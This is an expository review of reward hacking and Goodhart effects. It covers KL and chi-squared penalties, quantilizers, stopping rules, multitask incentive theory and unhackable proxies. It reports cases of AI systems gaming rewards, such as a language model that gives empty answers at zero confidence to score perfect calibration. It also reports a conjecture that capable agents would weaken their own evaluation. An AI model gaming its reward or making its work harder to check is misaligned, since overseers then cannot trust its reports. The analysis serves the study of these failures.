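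| Rise in average proxy score | about 20 | about 20 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |

Both versions use less divergence than picking the better of two answers, which takes 0.19 nats. With a normal discrepancy of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 20 would take 200 nats. The trick works because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability changes. For an answer made ten million times as likely, that logarithm is only about 16, and the average weights it by the tiny share of occasions on which the model gives that answer.

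Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A chat model that gave the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by less than 0.03, which is too little to be worthwhile. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

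Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the goal. In one counterexample, the goal is normal with standard deviation 1. Cases within one standard deviation of average have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error is zero on average at every level of the goal, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from near-average cases with large positive errors, and stronger selection brings the expected goal back to average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of some kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

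An upper limit on the reward would rule out the trick in the table, but it can distort the goal. A trading program whose reward stops counting profits and losses beyond some size has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

A more direct protection is to cap how much more likely any action can become than it is under a distribution the designer trusts, such as what a human operator might do. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) does this by ranking the actions in that distribution by proxy score and picking at random from the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer formally, including how to handle ties at the threshold.

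A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% does so at most once in 10,000 times, however inaccurate the proxy's scores for disastrous actions are, whereas a maximiser could choose a disastrous action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one, which is fairly safe even if we cannot be sure that any particular apple is sound.

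Best-of-n has a similar cap, since its ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. It can therefore make rare answers at least 10,000 times as likely, as the trick in the table does, only if n is at least 10,000. Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimisation with best-of-n. A cap protects against errors that are very harmful and very rare, but protects much less against padded or evasive answers that the starting model already gives quite often.

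The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted distribution is, and *Embedded Agency* points out that nobody has explained where one should come from. Lowering q tends to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer that builds a successor has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent of this type whose threshold the designer must set by hand. It lists as an open question when the agent could adjust the threshold itself.

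### Using the correlation between proxy and goal

If we know how well a proxy tracked the goal before training, we can calculate how far we can safely optimise it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the goal is r across the situations and actions that a starting policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and achieving less of the goal than the starting policy did. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a program that controls some of the cars and maximises average speed blocks the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

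Their method replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average under the new policy of (new probability / old probability) − 1. Because χ² averages the ratio rather than its logarithm, it penalises rare behaviour that becomes much more common far more heavily than KL does. Both versions of the trick in the table have a χ² of about 100.

Let g and m be the rises in the average goal and proxy, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

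g ≥ (m − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

On this scale, the proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the largest possible shift in the remainder from the proxy's rise leaves the part that must have come from the goal.

The bound requires a high correlation, r. For a single decision with a normally distributed proxy, it guarantees some improvement from drawing on the top half of actions only if r is above 0.60. For the top 10%, r must be above 0.81, and for the top 1%, above 0.96. With a smaller r, the goal may still improve, but the correlation cannot rule out a fall. The bound also assumes that the new policy takes only actions that the starting policy had some chance of taking.

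A second change matters in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions that two policies choose in a given situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer per conversation, the two comparisons are the same.

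The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
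| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The new penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the glucose task but little of it in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. For the chatbot, it was only slightly better than the KL penalty. These results are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do.

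Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case directly. Out of all reward functions with correlation r to the proxy, they find the one under which the current policy does worst, improve the policy against it, and repeat. The resulting guarantee is

g ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

This is the tightest bound that the correlation alone allows. Squaring both formulas shows that they are positive in exactly the same cases, when m² exceeds (1 − r²) × χ². The two bounds therefore certify the same policies as improvements, but the robust version gives a more accurate worst-case figure and a better target for training.

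In the experiments, the robust policies had better worst-case rewards than policies from the earlier method, as expected, since they were trained for that measure. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also had higher and steadier average rewards across a thousand sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. Liu and colleagues found that policies from the earlier method still visited situations the starting policy never reached, and a correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour gives no information about those situations. The cause was an undertrained network for estimating the probability ratios, and training it longer reduced the problem. They still had to try several values of r and keep the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

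### Stopping when the proxy's gains slow down

Occupancy measures also give a rule for when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy's occupancy measure as a point in a high-dimensional space. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal each rise at a constant rate in their own direction. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the goal's, training raises both at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the goal.

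Suppose the developer knows that the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction differ by at most an angle θ. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, every goal the developer considers possible still rises as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate, so the condition holds while that rate is above sin θ times the maximum. If θ is 30°, training should stop once the proxy gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it could inside the solid. Under steepest ascent the rate never rises during training, so training should stop the first time the rate falls below the threshold.

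Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 results from small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The goals and proxies were generated at random, so this rate does not predict what would happen with a carefully designed reward. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Such losses are hard to avoid because the rule stops as soon as any goal within the angle would suffer, even if nearly all the others would still gain. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate in large environments.

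The developer must supply θ, just as they must supply r, q and λ in the other methods, because none of these numbers can be worked out from the proxy score alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge some of the behaviour directly, which amounts to using a held-out measure.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Another option would be to put so much information into the proxy that it needs no limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on how much that would take. In its model, the designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes. A highly capable agent then learns how the world works and chooses whatever policy has the highest expected proxy score. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the harmless incompetence of an untrained system and the results of competently pursuing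 an arbitrary objective. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D(v, w)

bits of information about the goal. Here v is the threshold and w is roughly the value that comes from pursuing an arbitrary objective. D(v, w) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability w. Finally, p measures how attainable outcomes are. For any single outcome, it is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might be, and the formula uses the highest such chance.

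The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent will find that it can reach only one. A safe proxy has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group, so the designer incurs D about a million times over.

The total can be modest or astronomical, depending on v, w and p. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p at one in a million, D is 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The paper gets far larger figures by defining an outcome as everything a coding agent will ever observe. One such record might take terabytes, and a plan for every contingency might need millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long their records are. It reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.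 That may be true among all conceivable records, most of which are noise, but a coarser list of outcomes gives a much smaller figure.

How coarse the list can be depends on generalisation, which the main theorem excludes by treating the values of different outcomes as independent. Learning that one blackout is bad therefore gives no information about the next. An extension allows groups of outcomes with the same value. The paper argues that 1/p stays just as large, assuming that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. There is nearly always some way to keep the lights on, for example, so p for that group would be close to 1. The bound matters more where the goal depends on details that a broad group would miss. In the paper's example, an agent managing a power grid reduces outages in the short term by loosening the safety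 thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Designers can also drop the premise that the proxy is fixed in advance. If they can correct the agent as it works, or if it asks them about outcomes it is unsure of, they need to judge only the outcomes that turn out to be reachable. The paper recommends this approach, which depends on mistakes being visible and reversible. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises the proxy exactly. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze its weights, and the paper leaves open whether such a model would behave like a maximiser.

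The companion result, Goldilocks' law, can be explained by starting with an agent that chooses at random among the policies that look best to someone with no information. Light optimisation pressure of strength s multiplies the probability of a policy with proxy value m by about 1 + s × m, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The expected goal value then changes by about s times the covariance of the proxy and the goal across those policies. If the covariance is positive, light pressure helps, even if the proxy carries only a fraction of a bit of information. As the pressure grows, the agent concentrates on a few policies with extreme proxy values, and the average relationship across the original set no longer describes them.

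People could estimate that covariance by judging a sample of the starting model's behaviour, but they would have to keep judging as optimisation pressure rises. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh judgements in each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must break down when the rounds become very short.

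## What happens to the parts of the goal that a proxy leaves out

Fresh human judgements can improve a proxy only on the qualities that the judges consider. When a proxy leaves out part of the goal entirely, the gap between the proxy and the goal can grow even if the measurement has no noise. A school, a firm or an AI model has limited time, money or computing power, and whatever it uses to raise the score is unavailable for the rest of the goal. In the early 1990s, economists worked out what this means for pay, and AI researchers have since proved related results about reward functions.

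### Paying for one task when another goes unmeasured

Critics of paying teachers by test results argue that teachers would neglect whatever the tests omit, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed salary would be better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) puts this argument into mathematical form. A teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. This effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school. The test score is t₁ plus noise with variance σ², and the school pays a fixed salary plus α per point.

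The teacher works on basic skills until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. Thinking skills earn nothing, so the teacher works on them only until more effort would start to feel like a cost. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more effort on each task, and r is the teacher's aversion to risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. Each extra unit of measured effort therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, so the numerator is the school's gain in basic skills minus its loss in thinking skills.

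Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1 to the school and an hour on thinking skills is worth 1.5. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces 0.4 hours on thinking skills, the numerator is 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and a modest bonus makes sense. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the numerator is −0.2, and the school should ideally penalise high scores. Teachers could easily respond to a penalty by lowering their pupils' scores, so in practice the best bonus is zero. A more accurate test would not change this, because the test's noise appears only in the denominator.

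Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will do some work without a bonus, finds an hour of work equally tiring on any task, and produces nothing of value if they neglect the unmeasured task completely. Under these conditions, the best contract pays a fixed price, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

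For example, let the contractor's cost of working T hours a week be ½(T − 40)², and let the value of the job be the square root of t₁ × t₂. With fixed pay, the contractor works 40 hours and is happy to split them however the homeowner likes. Twenty hours on each task gives a value of 20. With a bonus of 5 for each hour spent on speed, the contractor works 45 hours, spends all of them on speed, and delivers a value of zero. Even a penny bonus would move every hour to speed, because the contractor is initially indifferent between the tasks. A contractor who took pride in careful work would shift hours more gradually, as in the general formula.

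An employer can also protect unmeasured work by dividing up the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers does best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. One teacher could teach basic skills for a bonus while another taught reasoning on a fixed salary. But some tasks are hard to separate, since a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care over the same item.

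The theory also fits a pattern in fast-food chains. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for current sales is less likely to make them neglect it. This evidence is suggestive, but franchisees and salaried managers may differ in other ways.

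### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

The same competition for resources arises when an AI system keeps improving a proxy for as long as it can. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of features that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up a shared resource, and the proxy counts only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resource to increase a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

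In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is to maximise their sum, but no feature can fall below zero and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each feature, or 20 in total. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality alone, optimising it raises each of these to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. Whether this is worse than before depends on where the system started, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that minimising the omitted features "may not even be suboptimal".

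Language models can show something similar. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained one to state well-calibrated confidence in its answers, with no reward for getting them right. The score penalised the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy almost nil. Being reliably wrong was an easier route to a perfect score, so competition for resources was not really the cause. Rewarding only correctness had a milder effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), where accuracy improved but calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

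Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition, called compactness, under which optimising any incomplete proxy is guaranteed to eventually push the goal's value to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness requires that, for every u, the states within the resource limit that are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimum values are ignored. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than u. They also prove that the guarantee holds only if the condition does.

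### Comparing the final state with the start

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that compactness does not capture when maximising a proxy is harmful. Its main example has two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, subject to x, y ≥ 0 and the resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal reaches its maximum of about 6.64 at about (3.32, 3.32). If the proxy is x alone, its maximum is at about (4.25, 0), where the goal is only 4.25. In the notation M = G + D, the discrepancy D is −y, so it grows as beauty declines.

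Neither of Neth's two starting points uses the whole resource, so x can rise for a while without reducing y. The table assumes the system uses the unused part first.

| Start | Goal at the start | Goal when the slack runs out | Goal at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

Maximising the proxy does harm when the starting point is (3, 3). It does a little good when the starting point is (2, 2), though stopping at (4, 2) would do far more. The last gains in x greatly reduce y, which falls by about 19 units for each further unit of x near (4.25, 0).

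Compactness is too weak a condition to distinguish the harmful case from the beneficial one, because it holds in this example from either start. The second theorem is still correct, because it guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough. Here y cannot fall below zero. If its minimum were −10, the system would end at about (4.32, −10), with a goal value of −5.68, having given up ten more units of y for 0.07 more of x.

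Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any goal whose value has a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The system's choices stay the same, but compactness no longer holds, because every feasible state has a value above 0 and those states extend downwards without limit. A condition for harm shouldn't depend on which numbers we attach to the same ranking.

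Minimal Balance, one of two replacements Neth proposes, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that maximises the goal. When it holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that maximising the proxy cannot produce the best possible state. The condition fails, for example, if the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Both the goal and the proxy are then highest at (0, 5), where the omitted feature x is at its minimum, so maximising the proxy also maximises the goal.

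Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature k is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with k at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves the goal value lower than it was at the start. In the example, the best state with y at zero has a goal value of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds in both cases, because the best state doesn't depend on where the system starts.

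Actual Balance is the more useful condition for deciding whether to pursue a proxy at all, but it is stronger than necessary. A school might improve after dropping either art or sport, if it used the time well, and still be worse off after dropping both. Actual Balance then fails for each subject, although a proxy that omits both will do harm. It would be enough to require that every state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the starting state.

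Neth also measures the loss from optimising a proxy. Maximising x instead of the goal loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, which is the most value it would be worth giving up to pursue the true goal. Compared with doing nothing, maximising x loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). These results cover only the final state, not how long it takes to get there, and they assume that the optimiser controls everything that affects the features. Neth infers that decision procedures that maximise a fixed metric are often self-defeating in the long run, which is plausible only where the optimisation gets close to its limit.

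### Proxies that never misrank two policies

A stricter approach is to require that switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the score on the goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a goal hackable, for a given set of policies, if the proxy and the goal rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the goal ranks one above the other.

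"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts every room equally is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are then worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen, although the two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

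The safe two-room proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the available policies include at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Then any unhackable proxy either gives all the available policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the goal does. This is because the proxy and the goal each rise in a fixed direction, as in Karwowski and colleagues' analysis, so if the two directions differ, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the goal. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are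 considered, because small changes are still available there. It also holds when only policies that are nearly, but not completely, predictable are considered.

The result changes if the set of policies is finite, for example if a developer chooses from ten finished models or allows only policies that never act at random. In that case, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal always exists, with one exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified. If the policies' occupancy measures all lie on a single line, every reward that isn't constant ranks them in one order or its reverse, so no such proxy exists.

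This guarantee covers only the existence of some unhackable proxy, so a developer's own proxy may still be hackable. The proof starts from the goal and gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse, so the resulting proxy may be barely simpler than the goal. In a small environment with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy that only removes distinctions the goal makes could tie just one pair of policies, and that tying three policies made the proxy constant.

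Unhackability is too demanding a requirement for most AI training. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should check the resulting policy before deploying it. They also acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because a robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishes and well on human values, even though a robot is unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

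Hackability is also a poor guide to the size or likelihood of the harm. If the directions in which the proxy and the goal rise fastest differ by one degree, the pair is hackable, yet a step in the proxy's direction still raises the goal at more than 99.9% of the maximum rate. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability whether the optimised policy is good or bad. In Neth's example, the proxy x is hackable because it ranks (4, 0) above (3, 3), but maximising it from (2, 2) still does some good. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues discussed earlier compares the result with a starting policy, so it would not count that case as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their definition as less strict for this kind of reason.

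### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the economic and AI arguments together, and claim that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation rather than a bug that developers can fix. In their model, an AI agent's work has N qualities, of which an evaluation scores only K. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them, and effort eᵢ on quality i produces gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. If people give quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it the weight rᵢ, the agent behaves as if its weights were

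λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored quality

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Unscored qualities lose the largest share of their true weight. Wang and Huang's first proposition is that they therefore get no more effort than they would under the best allocation, and strictly less if both allocations put some effort into everything. The proof of this part is sound, and it is a special case of the trade-off that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

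The proposition's further claim, that the total value must fall, needs the same condition about effort. If an omitted quality matters so little that the best allocation ignores it, the agent can ignore it too without lowering the total value. Because each quality depends only on its own effort, the model also leaves out work that improves several qualities at once. Wang and Huang accept that such work would reduce the distortion.

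They describe their assumptions as undeniable, but the model assumes more than that evaluation is finite. It also assumes that the evaluation measures some qualities and not others. A single number can combine all the qualities, and if it weights them correctly, maximising it gives the best allocation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more generally that a compressed score can preserve the whole ordering that a task needs. A score that is simpler than the goal therefore causes harm only if it also omits or misvalues something.

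Wang and Huang also derive an index meant to predict distortions before deployment, which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by its true weight. According to their corollary, a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. This is wrong, because effort depends on how each weight compares with the others. If two qualities both have a true weight of 1, the reward weights are 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second, λ = 0.5, and output is the square root of effort, then the agent's weights are 0.95 and 0.5. It therefore puts 78% of its effort into the first quality, when the best share is 50%.

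The second proposition concerns agents that use tools. If pairs of tools can interact, the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. This follows from the assumptions, but Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must keep growing, which depends on a link between coverage and distortion that they never prove.

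But in their own model, covering fewer qualities can reduce the loss. Suppose every quality has true weight 1, every scored quality has reward weight 1, λ is 0.5 and output is again the square root of effort. The agent loses 5.7% of the attainable value when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because fewer scored qualities draw less effort away from the others. It would grow if designers concentrated the same total reward on fewer qualities, but the paper doesn't assume that they do.

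Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start using resources to make its work harder to evaluate, and that more capability may then make the outcome worse for people. They argue that extra productive effort brings diminishing returns, so weakening the evaluation eventually benefits the agent more. They have not shown that there is a single threshold, and they assume that evaluation never gets easier as agents improve. That assumption is doubtful in mathematics, where a more capable agent may be able to supply a proof that a program can check.

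### When leaving something out does no harm

The effect of an omission depends heavily on what the proxy omits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained language models against an exact reward and versions of it with deliberate gaps. On new tasks, the exact reward raised the average true score from 0.731 to 0.871. One gap did no harm, but with another the true score fell to 0.667 while the flawed checker reported 0.940.

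One harmless case is when the scored and unscored tasks are complements, so that working on one makes the other easier. C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is then negative, and the case for a bonus is stronger than if the unmeasured task did not exist. Teaching a child to read fluently may make it easier to teach them history, and in an experiment with teacher bonuses in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, pupils also improved in subjects that earned no bonus. The tasks must be complements in the effort they take to teach, because two skills can be more valuable together and still compete for the same hour.

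*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar effect when it trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only the format of its answers. The model used the right format 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose by a third as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. Some of this gain may have come from the grader being able to read more of the answers. A complementary proxy can therefore be useful but still a poor substitute for rewarding accuracy itself.

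Leaving a feature out of a proxy can be harmless while there is slack, meaning that the proxy can rise without the omitted feature falling. In Neth's example, a system at (3, 3) can meet a target of x = 3.5 without reducing y, which raises the goal, x + y, from 6 to 6.5. An open-ended reward for x would still favour raising x after the slack ran out, when doing so means reducing y. But the proxy doesn't reward using the slack first. Moving from (3, 3) to (3.1, 0) also raises x, while the goal falls to 3.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system might waste omitted features in this way, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Their more optimistic results assume that the system gives up an omitted feature only to gain something the proxy counts.

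Setting a minimum for the omitted features gives more lasting protection. If y cannot fall below 3, maximising x from (3, 3) ends at (3.58, 3), where the goal is 6.58, or 99% of its maximum. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted features stay constant and the proxy values the others as the goal does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal. They also describe how to reach the best state by repeatedly choosing a new proxy that trades the feature worth least per unit of resource for the one worth most, while the other features stay fixed.

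Neth objects that both methods require people to control, and probably measure, the same features they left out of the proxy because those features were hard to measure. The objection is strongest against the second method, which needs an up-to-date value for every feature. A floor only requires checking that each omitted feature is above some level, and an authority can often tell that a school has stopped teaching art even if it can't measure how good the teaching was. But a school that must provide two hours of art a week still has a reason to spend as little as possible on them.

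## When those who are measured know the rule

A school that knows exactly how an authority will judge it can look for the easiest way to satisfy the rule, such as giving the shortest art lesson that still counts. If every school gained the same number of marks from its shortcuts, the authority could subtract that number from each average and lose no information. But some head teachers are better than others at drilling pupils for an exam, and some refuse to do it. A high mark may come from good teaching or from skilful drilling, and the authority cannot tell which. This confusion gets worse as the authority rewards marks more.

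### Using the data less than it seems to deserve

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this confusion and show that a decision-maker can often judge people more accurately by committing to rely less on their data. Suppose a university sets scholarships by a test score. Each applicant has a natural level η, the score they would get if nothing depended on the test, and a gaming ability γ, which is how easily they can raise that score by studying to the test. The university wants each scholarship y to match η as closely as possible, and announces the rule

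y = βx + constant

where x is the applicant's score and β is the weight on it. Pushing the score above η costs the applicant (x − η)²/(2γ), so they carry on until the last point costs as much as it earns. Their score is then

x = η + βγ

In the notation M = G + D, the score x is the proxy M, η is the goal G, and βγ is the discrepancy D, which now grows with the weight the university puts on the test. The constant can cancel the average of γ, so only differences in γ matter.

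If η and γ are independent and each has variance 1, the scores have variance 1 + β², of which 1 comes from η. By the shrinkage formula applied to noisy exam marks, the weight that best fits these scores is 1/(1 + β²).

A university that has only seen scores from before the test mattered will choose β = 1, since those scores equal η. Applicants then game the test, which accounts for half the variance in the next set of scores. Even with the right constant, the expected squared error is now 1, no better than giving every applicant the same scholarship. If the university re-fits the rule to each year's data, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. It settles at about 0.68, where fitting the new data produces the same weight.

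For any weight, the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little credit for real differences in η, and the second is the error from gaming that affects the scholarships. The total is about 0.32 at β = 0.68 and reaches its minimum, about 0.29, at β = 0.59. Frankel and Kartik also split the error a second way, into the part due to information about η that is missing from the scores and the part due to the university not making the best use of the scores.

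| Weight on the test | Error from uninformative scores | Error from not making the best use of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (keep re-fitting) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust the old data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 gives applicants less reason to game, so the share of the variance in scores that comes from η rises from 68% to 74%. The drawback is that the university uses the scores less than it could. This loss is tiny at first, because the re-fitted rule already makes the best use of its data and small departures from the best choice have little effect, whereas the reduction in gaming helps from the first step.

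The university has a reason to break its commitment. Once applicants have sat the test expecting a weight of 0.59, the best fit to their scores is 0.74, and switching to it would cut that year's error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if later applicants expect 0.74 and the university uses it, they game more and the error rises to 0.37. Re-fitting from there brings the weight back down to 0.68. Competition makes the commitment harder to keep, because one college among hundreds has little effect on how applicants prepare. If it underuses the scores, it makes worse decisions and gets almost none of the benefit of reduced gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to impose the lower weight.

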